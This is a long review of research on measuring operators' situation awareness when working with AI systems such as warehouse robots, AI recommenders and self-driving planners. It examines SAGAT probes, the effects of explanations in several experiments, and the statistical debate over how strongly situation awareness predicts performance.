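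Some researchers doubt that adding up individual scores can capture teamwork. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) treats awareness in a human–AI team as a property of the whole system that cannot be measured part by part. It recommends, among other methods, giving the team a "roadblock" and assessing how the members notice and respond to it together. This test can show that one member had a warning and failed to pass it on. But when a team handles the roadblock badly, the result alone does not show whether the operator missed the problem or knew about it and could not act. Evaluators of an explanation need to know which, so they still need to probe individuals. The framework's own list of useful methods includes a team version of SAGAT.

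The right test also depends on when the explanation is given. In a talk, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley distinguishes live displays from backward-looking explanations, as the National Academies committee does. If explanations mainly build mental models, freeze probes about an event are an unfair test of an explanation given after it. A better test is to bring the person back later, present a new situation without the explanation, and see whether they understand the new situation sooner.

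The distinction is useful but not absolute, because people sometimes get an explanation in time to use it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an experimental assistant, RoboLeader, that recommended route changes to the operator of a convoy and in some versions added a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead". The reason explains why RoboLeader recommended the change, but the operator gets it before deciding, and it concerns the road ahead. The National Academies committee likewise accepts that explanations can inform a decision directly if there is time to read them. Probes during the task are therefore reasonable for any explanation that people receive while they can still use it.

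### A set of probes for a warehouse robot

Suppose a supervisor in a simulator watches six robots carry bins to a packing station while people pick items in the same aisles. Robot 4 normally uses aisle C, but today it turns into aisle E, and a message on the supervisor's screen reads "Rerouted: aisle C blocked." The experimenter freezes the simulation a few seconds later. The following probes cover the task, the agent and the teamwork.

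| Subject | Level | Probe | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Perception | Which aisles have people in them? | The simulator's record of the floor, not the robots' sensor data |
| Task | Comprehension | Which waiting bin belongs to the most urgent order? | The order deadlines and the location of each bin |
| Task | Projection | Which aisle will be the most crowded in two minutes if nobody intervenes? | A run of the simulator forward from the freeze |
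| Agent | Perception | Which aisles does robot 4's map mark as blocked? | The map in the robot's memory, even where it is wrong |
| Agent | Comprehension | What made robot 4 leave its usual route: a blocked aisle, its battery, other robots or a new order? | Reruns of the route planner with these factors changed |
| Agent | Projection | Which aisle will robot 4 enter after aisle E? | A run of the planner and simulator forward from the freeze |
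| Agent | Projection under other conditions | Which aisle would robot 4 take if its map now showed aisle C as clear? | A rerun with only the map changed |
| Teamwork | Perception | Who has the job of clearing aisle C? | The log of task assignments |
| Teamwork | Comprehension | Which robot cannot continue until you act? | The control software's list of open requests |
| Teamwork | Projection | What will that robot do if you don't respond within 30 seconds? | The time-out rule in the software, confirmed by a rerun |

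The floor and the robot's map need separate probes because they can differ. While a pallet is lying in aisle C, a supervisor who has seen it can guess what the map contains, and one who has only read the message can guess that there is a pallet. The experimenter should therefore include some freezes after a worker has taken the pallet away but before the map has changed. A supervisor who is following both will report that aisle C is clear and that robot 4's map marks it as blocked. In the road test by Kenny and colleagues, a dashboard label was similarly right about the planner but wrong about the road.

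### Three traps in writing probes

The message on the supervisor's screen contains the answer to the question of why robot 4 changed its route. Anyone who has read it and remembers it will choose "a blocked aisle", while a control group without the message has to work out the reason from the robots' movements. A difference between the groups on this question would mostly show that the first group had read and remembered the message. That is useful to know, since an explanation that nobody takes in can't help anyone, but it is weak evidence of understanding. It is better to ask something that requires the supervisor to use the explanation, such as which other robots will avoid aisle C. Ideally, the control group can also work out the answer from its screen, but less easily.

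This problem may affect published findings. In one experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report, people predicted the future state of a supply-carrying robot better when its display also showed its projected resource use and arrival time. If the probes asked for those figures, people could have read the answers on the screen before the freeze.

An awareness test can also go wrong when the system's explanations are unfaithful. Suppose the planner sent robot 4 down aisle E because the robot's battery was low and the charger is there, but a separate program produced the message by choosing the most common reason for a detour. If the experimenter copies the answer key from the message, a supervisor who believes the false explanation gets the point, and one who correctly suspects the battery loses it. The score becomes more misleading as the explanations get worse. Sanneman and Shah recognise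 that a system may perform its task well and explain itself badly, and they recommend telling users how good its explanations are, but a tester needs an answer key that does not depend on the explanation.

Reruns can supply one. The experimenter restores the moment before the turn, marks aisle C as clear on the map and runs the planner again. If robot 4 still takes aisle E, the blockage was not necessary for the detour. But changing one factor at a time can mislead. If the blocked aisle and the low battery were each enough to cause the detour, removing only one would leave the robot in aisle E, and it would look as if neither mattered. The experimenter also has to try removing both.

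For a neural network with thousands of inputs, even many reruns may not isolate a reason. It is then safer to ask what would happen under a specific change than to ask "why". In the road test, nobody could have scored an answer to "Why did the car stop?", because the researchers never found the trigger. But they got a definite answer to "Would it stop here without the cone?" by removing the cone.

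An awareness test should also ask about things other than the AI system. A supervisor reading about robot 4's battery isn't watching the person who has just stepped into aisle E. Sanneman and Shah warn that explanations can overload people who are busy with other tasks, but their proposed SAGAT-like test covers only the AI system's behaviour, so it could not detect a loss of awareness of anything else.

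Merging all the probes into one score can hide a loss of awareness. Suppose a test has eight probes about the robots and four about the floor, and a new explanation raises accuracy on the robot probes from 50% to 70% but lowers accuracy on the floor probes from 80% to 65%. The merged score rises from 60% to about 68%, although the supervisor now knows less about where people are walking. Researchers need to report the two scores separately and decide before the experiment how large a loss on the floor probes they would accept.

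### Agreement between person and AI

Writing probes and finding reliable answers to them takes a lot of work. A shortcut is to have a person and an AI system judge the same situation independently and count how often they agree. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) used agreement as a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness, meaning a common understanding of the information that the person and the system both need for their goals.

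In each of two phases, 90 participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who had to decide whether a probe should land. Some groups first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere, and some of these groups also had to answer a question about each screen. Control groups did not see these screens. Everyone then looked at six charts of the planned trajectory, which half of the groups also had to rate one by one, and chose to land or abort. The "AI Mission Computer" gave its recommendation only after this choice, and participants could then change their minds. Each participant made ten such decisions.

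In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always right. Before seeing it, participants with information about the conditions made the same choice as the computer in about 80% to 95% of cases, compared with about 60% to 85% for those without the information (p = 0.0001). Rating the charts had no significant effect. After seeing the recommendation, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time on average, because those without the information switched to the computer's choice more often.

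When the computer is never wrong, however, agreeing with it is the same as being right. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh concede in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, their earlier account of this phase, that it "conflates team agreement with task performance". A participant who understood the weather and the charts could have agreed with the computer every time without knowing anything about the computer. The groups that saw the conditions also learned, before the landing decision, whether the computer had classified the conditions as safe or risky, and that classification was always correct. Some of their higher agreement may have come from this hint and not from the screens.

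In the second phase, the computer's recommendation was right 60% of the time. It failed in certain weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose to the participants. Srivastava and colleagues now took 60% as the ideal level of agreement, since someone who judged every landing correctly would agree with the computer only when it was right. Initial agreement was about 60% to 75% without information about the conditions and 55% to 70% with it. The second range is closer to the ideal, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21).

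Even a participant who hits the ideal exactly may have understood very little. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the computer is right, *a* the participant's rate of agreement in those cases, and *b* the rate of agreement when the computer is wrong. Since there are only two options, disagreeing with a wrong recommendation means making the right decision. So

agreement = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

correct decisions = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*).

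With *r* = 1, the second term disappears from both lines and the two measures are identical. With *r* = 0.6, they can differ widely. Out of ten landings, a perfect judge agrees with the computer on the six it gets right and on none of the others. Someone who agrees on only two of those six, and on all four of the computer's mistakes, also reaches 60% agreement but makes only two correct decisions. A participant who tosses a coin will agree on about five landings, one fewer than the perfect judge.

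Srivastava and colleagues removed this ambiguity for the final decisions by separating the cases in which the computer was right from those in which it was wrong. As participants got more information about the conditions, their agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40%, and the effect of the information was significant (p = 0.0006). This is the study's most persuasive result, though participants with the information still accepted roughly four in ten of the computer's mistakes. The researchers had designed these mistakes so that novices could detect them.

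The result is about the quality of decisions, and Srivastava and colleagues had no direct measure of awareness for participants who did not see the conditions. They infer that shared awareness improved because performance did, reasoning that high-performing teams have shared mental models. This assumes a connection that they could have tested with a separate measure of awareness. Matching decisions can also come from different understandings of the situation. For example, a commander might abort because of a dust storm while the computer recommends aborting because of the heating rate.

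Before the recommendation appears, the experimenter could ask the commander two questions: "Should the probe land?" and "What will the computer recommend?" The answers would reveal more than a count of how often the commander and the computer agree. The experimenter can mark the first answer against the facts of the scenario and the second against the computer's actual output. If the computer is about to recommend a dangerous landing, a commander who understands both the conditions and the computer will answer "no" to the first question and "land" to the second. Both answers are correct, but a count of agreements would record a failure of shared awareness.

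## Do explanations improve operators' situation awareness?

Displays that explain what an AI system is doing improve operators' situation awareness in some experiments and have no effect in others. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency, the design of displays that show what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. About half of the experiments were military, and many involved drones. Nine measured situation awareness, with the same mixed results, and none found that a more transparent display made it worse.

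Two of the improvements came from displays that gave people information they could not easily have worked out themselves. In one experiment, people monitored a robotic squad member as it moved through an urban area. Their comprehension and projection improved when the display also showed hazards, constraints on the robot's movement and the uncertainty of its information. In the other, people managed a joint mission of helicopters and drones. Their SAGAT scores rose when symbols showed the events that had prompted the agent's suggestions, the likely outcomes and their uncertainty.

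Adding the purpose of a robot's actions to its messages made no difference in an experiment where people monitored and controlled the robot. One version of the robot announced what it had detected and what it was doing, with messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Another version added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". People can easily guess that purpose from the shorter message, so it would have been surprising if the longer one had helped.

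Other findings of no effect are harder to interpret because many of the experiments were small. Across all 17, samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. An experiment with 20 people on each of two displays would detect a true improvement of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. Experiments of that size would therefore produce mixed results even if every display helped by that amount.

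The studies also used different measures. One found an improvement with SAGAT but none with SART. Some of the positive results, including one from nuclear control-room operators, are based on self-ratings and may reflect confidence more than awareness.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. All the experiments compared less information with more, often adding the agent's reasons and then its predictions. When awareness improved after the predictions were added, researchers could not tell whether the predictions would have helped without the reasons.

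### A robot teammate in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured each level of awareness separately. They had 48 people (average age 22) watch a human player and a robot work on a house in Minecraft. The robot fetched wood and stone and crafted tools and planks, while the human built the house. Viewers could see the game from both players' points of view throughout.

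Each person watched three episodes of about ten minutes each, in random order. One had no explanation. Another had a status text giving the robot's current action, such as "Craft Axe", and its estimate of what the human was doing. The remaining episode showed the robot's rules as decision trees and highlighted the branch in use.

The trees were complete and accurate because the researchers had written the robot's rules as trees. Each tree was also tiny, with two tests on the path to each of its four results. The robot used one tree to infer what the human was doing. It used the other to choose its next action, based on that result and facts such as the amount of wood in the chest.

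The researchers interrupted each episode every two minutes to ask three SAGAT questions at each level. Each viewer was asked 45 questions per level over the three episodes.

| Level | Example of a probe | Status text compared with no explanation | Decision trees compared with no explanation | Test across all three displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not significant |
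| Comprehension | True or false: the robot uses the amount of wood in the chest to decide | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) | χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001 |
| Projection | What has to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone? | No significant gain reported | Better (p < 0.05) | F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05 |

Viewers also scored higher on comprehension with the trees than with the status text (p < 0.05). A rough effect size for comprehension is Kendall's *W* = 34.2/(48 × 2), or about 0.36, where 0 means that viewers' scores ranked the three displays in no consistent order and 1 means that every viewer's scores ranked them in the same order. For projection, the choice of display accounts for roughly 8% of the variation within viewers' scores, a fairly modest effect.

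The explanations did not improve perception because they added little that the perception questions tested. Of the 12 perception questions that Paleja and colleagues wrote, ten asked for quantities, such as how much stone the human was carrying or how many planks were on the house, which neither explanation was designed to report. The other two asked what the robot and the human were doing, which viewers could see on the players' screens. The result is still useful because it shows that reading the explanations did not noticeably lower people's scores on everything else in the game, though these viewers only had to watch.

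The comprehension questions were much closer to what the explanations displayed. Of the 17 true-or-false questions, eight asked whether the robot could perform a certain action under its current strategy, and nine asked whether it used a certain piece of information. Anyone who remembered the decision tree could answer both kinds. The status text was less complete, but each message named something the robot could do, so a viewer who read several messages would get some of the questions right. Much of the comprehension gain may therefore have come from reading and remembering the display, one of the problems with probes described in the previous section.

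Projection required more work because, to say what would make the robot mine cobblestone, a viewer had to find that action at the end of a branch and trace the branch back through its conditions. The gain was small even though the complete rules were very few and had been on the screen moments before the freeze. Most AI systems have no such short set of rules to display, so projection could be harder to improve with a realistic system.

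### Concept labels in a self-driving car

The most realistic evidence comes from Kenny and colleagues, who published a much expanded version of their road-test study in *Nature* in September 2026. Several of them work for Motional, the company whose car they tested.

The car's original planner learned from 80 hours of human driving and compared 146 candidate paths at each step. A neural network *E* combined each path *τᵢ* with a summary *h* of the scene, and a final layer *R* turned the result into the path's score:

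*rᵢ* = *R*(*E*(*h*, *τᵢ*)).

In the modified planner, the concept classifier *C* and a new scoring layer *R′* take the place of *R*:

*r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τᵢ*))).

Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the two new parts together. *C* learned to reproduce the labels of up to three million driving scenes, such as "Close to another vehicle" for any scene with another vehicle within three metres. *R′* learned to choose the same path as the original planner. In simulation, the modified planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

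The dashboard shows how probable each concept is, but a driver also needs to know how much each one affects the decision. *R′* is a neural network too, and can give one concept a lot of weight and another almost none. In one of the two training sets, five of the eight concepts described the car's own movement, such as turning left or going slowly. A peak in "Approaching stopped vehicle" just before the car brakes is reason to suspect that this concept caused the braking, but doesn't prove it.

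The planner can also drive well while its labels are often wrong. A classifier's F1 score is high only if it catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. The average score for these concepts was 0.31 out of a possible 1. The classifier caught 77% of real cases, but most of its positive labels were false alarms. Scores for individual concepts ranged from 0.82 for "Slow" to nearly zero for "Close to cyclist".

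Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate labels can be particularly useful because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn. The argument is a good one when the user is an engineer who knows which labels are unreliable, but a driver who doesn't know may take a low cyclist probability to mean that the road is clear.

### Three wrong diagnoses on the track

Kenny and colleagues tested the labels on a private track, where safety drivers thought aloud before and after considering them. In three situations that the researchers had not planned, a driver started with a wrong idea about the car and revised it.

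One was the phantom vehicle beside the traffic cone. The researchers compared the car's behaviour with and without the cone by measuring the distance between the curves for each case. The speed curves were 1.6 apart and the label curves 7.37 apart, while curves from random events averaged more than 200 apart. The cone clearly had very little to do with the stop.

In another incident, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver steered away from them, the probability fell and the car set off again. This is weaker evidence than the cone test, because moving the car changed its position and starting point as well as its distance from the parked cars.

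The labels in this incident also came from a different version of the network, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not affect the path. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning. Yet the label predicted when the car would stop and start, and that was enough to help the driver. Someone who only needs to know whether the car is about to move can rely on such a label, but an engineer who wants to change the car's behaviour needs to know what causes it.

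In the remaining incident, with the cyclist, the driver first assumed that the car was stopping because it had detected the cyclist, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The near-zero cyclist label only gave the driver a reason for suspicion. The researchers discovered afterwards that the planner was badly configured, although the article credits the explanations with revealing this.

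That suspicion was valuable, since the driver became more careful before anybody knew the cause. But no comparison group drove without the labels, so it is hard to say how much of the added caution came from the display and how much from repeatedly driving towards a cyclist in an experimental car.

The planner was also unusually likely to behave strangely. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an early experimental version with "notable gaps". In simulation, it avoided collisions in more than 90% of tests when following a lane or slowing from high speed, but in only 81% when starting from a stop. A more mature car would surprise its driver less often, so the driver would have fewer chances to benefit from the labels.

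### The same incidents online

Kenny and colleagues tested whether other people would make the same mistakes by showing replays of the three incidents to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 people recruited online. The participants first watched each replay without the labels, then chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what the car would do if something changed. They also rated their confidence in both answers and explained the prediction in their own words. Then they watched the replay with the labels and answered again.

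Before seeing the labels, people in the online group tended to give the same wrong reasons as the safety drivers, so the drivers' first diagnoses were evidently natural to make from the car's behaviour alone. After seeing the labels, eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved.

"Improved" is a broad category here. It includes people who switched from the wrong reason to the right one, but also people who kept the right reason and became more confident, or kept the wrong one and became less confident. Asking the same question twice, with new information in between, also suggests to people that their first answer needs changing. The survey had no control group to show how large this effect was. In their earlier online test with 120 people, Kenny and colleagues did include a control group, and the labels lowered agreement with the driver's mistaken theory, so the repeated question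 is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

The written answers support the same conclusion. Kenny and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to judge which of each person's two answers was closer to the true reason. They adjusted the model's instructions using the experts' answers, then applied those instructions once, unchanged, to the online group's answers. GPT-5 judged the answers written after seeing the labels to be closer to the truth significantly more often than chance.

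People who got better at choosing the reason for the car's behaviour also tended to get better at predicting its behaviour. Kenny and colleagues take this as evidence that good predictions indicate a good mental model, and they rely on this inference in their next experiment. But the two questions were closely related. Someone who believes the car is stopping for a cone will naturally predict that it would drive on without the cone. The correlation therefore shows that people's answers were consistent, but not that people who correctly explain one stop can predict the car's behaviour in a different situation.

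### The SAGAT experiment

Kenny and colleagues then tested awareness with footage from public roads in Las Vegas. Their experimental planner was not safe enough to control a car in traffic, so a safety driver drove by hand for several hours while the concept network ran in the background. The researchers chose six surprising events from the recordings, such as an unnecessary stop, and six ordinary ones.

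The surprising events resembled the incidents on the track, with two clips for each of three labels. In each clip, the human driver behaved much as the planner had on the track. The recordings contained no cyclists, so the researchers used a pedestrian label instead.

They recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 99. Of these, 51 saw the concept labels and 48 saw placeholder explanations that gave the car's speed and steering. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six two-choice questions: four about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection.

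The results below are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the group with labels did better.

| Level | Surprising events, *d* (95% interval) | Ordinary events, *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 (0.86 to 1.72) | 0.09 (−0.31 to 0.48) |
| Comprehension | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.41) | −0.51 (−0.91 to −0.11) |
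| Projection | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.01) | −0.14 (−0.54 to 0.25) |

The gains for surprising events are large. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person with labels would outscore a random person without them about 82% of the time on perception, 76% on comprehension and 67% on projection.

Kenny and colleagues published the intervals for surprising events. Those for ordinary events come from the standard formula for the uncertainty of *d*, which also reproduces the published intervals:

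standard error = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*²/(2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))].

For comprehension of ordinary events, *d* = −0.514 (*n*₁ = 51, *n*₂ = 48), with a standard error of 0.204. The 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.91 to −0.11.

### How much of the gain is better awareness?

The perception gain is the largest of the three and the easiest to explain without any improvement in awareness of the road. Kenny and colleagues give "What are the inputs to the AV?" as the general form of a perception question. The labels nearly answer it, since they show what the planner is responding to. The control group saw only speed and steering, which don't help answer it. If the specific probes followed that form, many would have tested whether people read the display and remembered it after the screen went black.

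The manual driving causes a different problem for the comprehension questions. A person was driving the car in every clip, so the true answer to "Why is the AV doing that?" was the safety driver's reason, but the experiment had to treat the reason the planner would have had as correct. The two could easily differ. The route had no traffic cones, so the researchers used pedestrians in place of the cone in the clips that stood in for the phantom vehicle. A viewer who thought the car had slowed for a pedestrian may have correctly identified the driver's reason but not the planner's.

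The labels also didn't affect the car's path in these clips. On the track, Kenny and colleagues could check a label by removing the cone or moving the car and watching how the planner responded. They couldn't do this in Las Vegas because the planner wasn't driving. The experiment therefore tested whether people could use the labels to work out a planner's likely behaviour from film of somebody else's driving. This is a reasonable test of whether people understand the labels, but it is quite different from testing their awareness in a car that is driving itself.

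The gain in projection is the most convincing, because questions like "What would the AV do if...?" require people to apply the label to a situation they haven't seen rather than repeat what was on the display. It is also the smallest gain, as it was in the Minecraft experiment.

All three gains rest on only six surprising clips. Averaging over 99 people gives a precise estimate of how the labels affect understanding of those clips, but it is much weaker evidence about other surprising events, especially because the researchers chose clips that resembled incidents in which the labels had already helped. A stronger test would use many more events and include some in which the labels were misleading.

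The experiment also compared the labels with only one alternative, a display of speed and steering figures. Kenny and colleagues wanted to compare concept-based explanations with no explanation, and they say they knew of no other method that builds explanations into this kind of planner. The figures were a fair way to give the control group something to read. But a much simpler display, such as one that outlines the object the car is responding to, could also help a driver. Showing that the labels did better than the figures therefore doesn't show that a concept network is the best way to inform a driver.

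### A possible loss in ordinary driving

Kenny and colleagues included ordinary events to check that the labels did no harm, and report no significant differences. They conclude that the explanations helped in surprising situations "without adversely affecting situational awareness during routine operations". Their comprehension figures cast doubt on the claim of no harm, because the group with labels scored half a standard deviation lower and the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely below zero.

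The difference is not significant because of a Bonferroni correction. Running many tests will probably produce a few significant results by luck, so the correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Three levels of awareness and two kinds of event make six tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0083. The *p*-value for the comprehension loss is slightly higher, at about 0.012. If the correction covered only the three tests on ordinary events, the threshold would be about 0.0167 and the loss would be significant. The published result therefore fits a correction for six tests.

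Correcting for six tests sensibly guards against reporting benefits that aren't real, but it also makes a real harm easier to miss. To show that the labels are safe for ordinary driving, the researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept, such as 0.2 standard deviations, and then show that any larger loss is unlikely. The interval extends to −0.91, so the results don't show this.

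The loss may still be a fluke. Each clip had only one comprehension question, so the result depends on six questions, and one or two badly worded ones could have produced much of it. The loss could also plausibly be real, because most people can guess why a car slows down in ordinary traffic, and a display with many false alarms could lead them to abandon a correct guess.

If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often the car does something surprising. Half of the clips in the experiment were surprising, which is far more than a driver should expect on the road. If the labels raised the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points in surprising events and lowered it by ten points in ordinary ones, they would lower average comprehension once ordinary events were more than twice as common as surprising ones. A driver might still want the labels, because misunderstanding a routine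 stop usually matters less than misunderstanding a dangerous one. The display could reduce the loss by hiding the labels when the car behaves as people expect.

### When explanations help

Explanations are most likely to improve awareness when they answer a question that operators would otherwise get wrong. Designers can therefore give operators the probes without any explanation first and see which ones they fail. A message announcing what the robot is doing can hardly help if nearly everyone already knows. But if nearly everyone wrongly blames the traffic cone when the robot stops, the display should explain the cause of the stop.

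The operator's role may matter as well. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the 17 experiments they reviewed by what people had to do. In six, people judged proposals from the agent, in five they supervised it and could step in, and in six they only monitored it. The review found the most promising effects on awareness and performance when people judged proposals or supervised. One possible reason is that people read an explanation more carefully when they have to act on it. But explanations also improved awareness in three experiments where people only monitored, the one with the robotic squad member in an urban area and the Minecraft and Las Vegas experiments.

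People also need time to read the explanation. The viewers in Minecraft and Las Vegas could give the display as much attention as they liked because they were not driving or building anything, but the safety drivers on the track had a job to do. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers wrote on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. No experiment has yet measured whether drivers can understand these labels during an emergency and still keep track of the road.

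The cyclist incident shows how easily a driver can miss an important label. "Close to cyclist" was near zero from the first test, but the driver became aware of it only over time, because a number that fails to rise doesn't attract attention the way a sudden peak does. To notice it, the driver had to see the cyclist, remember that there was a label for cyclists, and realise that its probability should have been high. The car's software could have made that comparison, since its sensors had detected the cyclist and its planner had not responded. A warning about the mismatch would have given the driver the same reason for caution on the first approach.

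## Does better situation awareness lead to better work?

Researchers who test an explanation with probes usually also care whether it improves people's work. Operators who know what is happening should make better decisions, so a display that raises awareness should lead to quicker responses and fewer accidents. In Endsley's theory, good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since an operator may understand the situation perfectly and have no time to act. Many researchers nevertheless evaluate displays and training by awareness alone and assume that performance will improve too.

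That shortcut works only if raising a person's awareness also improves their performance. Far less of the evidence addresses this than whether people with higher awareness scores perform better.

### How strong is the correlation?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reports that the average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, so these figures suggest a fairly strong link.

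In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) went back to the papers behind the figures and found that Endsley had averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant (p < 0.05) or nearly so (p < 0.10). Suppose a study compares awareness with three measures of performance and finds correlations of 0.50, 0.10 and −0.05, of which only the 0.50 is significant. The average is about 0.18, but under Endsley's method the study counts as 0.50.

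This filter also sets a minimum for the correlations in the average. The median study had 24 participants. With that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, and about 0.27 to be nearly significant. Every study of that size in the average therefore contributed a correlation of at least about 0.27, and would have done so even if awareness had nothing to do with performance.

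When Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the overall average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The filter had removed 124 of these correlations. About 222 of the 241, or 92%, were below 0.46. The drop in the average was smaller for SPAM than for SAGAT.

Even 0.29 may be too high. In 14 of the papers, Bakdash and colleagues counted another 139 relationships that the researchers had evidently tested but either described only as non-significant or didn't report. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. One of them analysed 54 data points from ten participants as independent, which makes a result look much more certain than it is.

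### One significant result is easy to find

Endsley also gave each paper a score for how well awareness predicted performance. A paper got 1 if it contained at least one significant positive correlation, 0.5 if its best result was nearly significant, and 0 otherwise. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten therefore got the same score as a paper with ten out of ten.

Bakdash and colleagues worked out how easy it is to get full marks. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant. The median paper reported three correlations, so the chance of at least one significant result is

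1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79.

About 80% of papers would get full marks even though each test was more likely to fail than to succeed. With ten correlations per paper, nearly all would. If awareness and performance were unrelated, 14% of papers with three correlations would still get full marks, as would 40% of those with ten. These percentages assume that the tests in a paper are independent. Tests on the same people usually overlap, which lowers the percentages somewhat, but papers with more tests still have a better chance of a high score.

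According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley's sensitivity figures rely on the same kind of scoring, which is another reason to be wary of the 94% for SAGAT.

Endsley's justification, which Bakdash and colleagues quote, was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures." This is reasonable, since averaging in irrelevant pairs of measures would make awareness look less useful than it is. Knowing the altitude of every aircraft should help a controller keep them apart, but there is no reason it should help the controller type faster. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, repeat the objection that the critics ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They also restate the original finding that 89% of studies with objective measures found awareness predictive, with an average correlation of 0.46.

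But the filter selects statistically significant pairs, whether or not they are relevant. It can let an irrelevant pair through by luck and, with only 24 people in the study, can easily exclude a relevant one. A better method would be to have experts choose the relevant pairs from the task analysis, without seeing the results, and then average all of those pairs. That average might well be higher than 0.29, but the 0.46 figure doesn't help to estimate it.

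Later work supports a moderate link. In *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, Bakdash et al. (2021) searched the literature systematically and combined 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, also reports a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Both found a link, so the dispute is about its size.

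### What is a correlation of 0.26 worth?

Awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance (the correlation squared, 0.26² ≈ 0.07). The rest comes from other factors, such as skill, workload, luck and measurement error.

If the correlation between awareness and performance were due entirely to awareness improving performance, raising awareness by one standard deviation would raise performance by roughly 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average operator from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Explanations rarely raise awareness by that much. In the Las Vegas experiment by Kenny and colleagues, projection improved by 0.61 standard deviations, so the expected performance gain would be only 0.61 × 0.26 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations.

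An experiment would need about 600 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.16. None of the 17 experiments in the transparency review by van de Merwe and colleagues came close to that size. We should therefore expect small studies to find better awareness but no significant change in performance, even if awareness does improve performance.

The forecast may be too low, because random error in an awareness test weakens the test's correlation with other measures. If the test had a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, the predicted gain from one standard deviation of awareness would be 0.26/0.7, or about 0.37, which is still modest.

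The correlation also varies widely around the average. Bakdash and co-authors estimate that in an individual case it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. That range matters more than the average to anyone testing one display for one job, because awareness might predict performance in that job well or not at all. The relationship may also be curved. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance, and an ordinary correlation can understate the strength of such a relationship.

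### Correlation and cause

Skilled people tend both to be more aware of their situation and to perform better, so awareness and performance can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Performance can also affect awareness, since an operator whose work is going smoothly has more attention to spare for the wider situation. And as Bakdash and colleagues note, some researchers have measured awareness by task performance itself, which guarantees a correlation.

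Researchers can account for differences in ability by measuring them. *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* reports that some measures of awareness improved predictions of performance even after the researchers accounted for a large number of cognitive tests. The improvement came mainly from questions asked while the task was running. When the researchers asked the same questions off line, the answers added nothing to two of the predictions and only 2% to the third. This is a problem for SAGAT in particular, because researchers who use it stop the task to ask questions.

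Another way to test this is to follow the same person over time. *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management* (2018) describes an experiment in which people monitored the movements of other vessels around a simulated submarine. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants to rate their workload. As in earlier studies, people with higher awareness performed better. But changes in a person's awareness during the task didn't predict how well that person did next. A rise in workload did predict worse performance.

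The comparison within one person is closer to what a designer needs to know, because an explanation is supposed to change what a given operator knows. The result doesn't prove that awareness has no effect. Each freeze allows only a few probes, so much of the apparent change in a person's score is noise that could easily hide a real effect. The researchers call for more work on the question.

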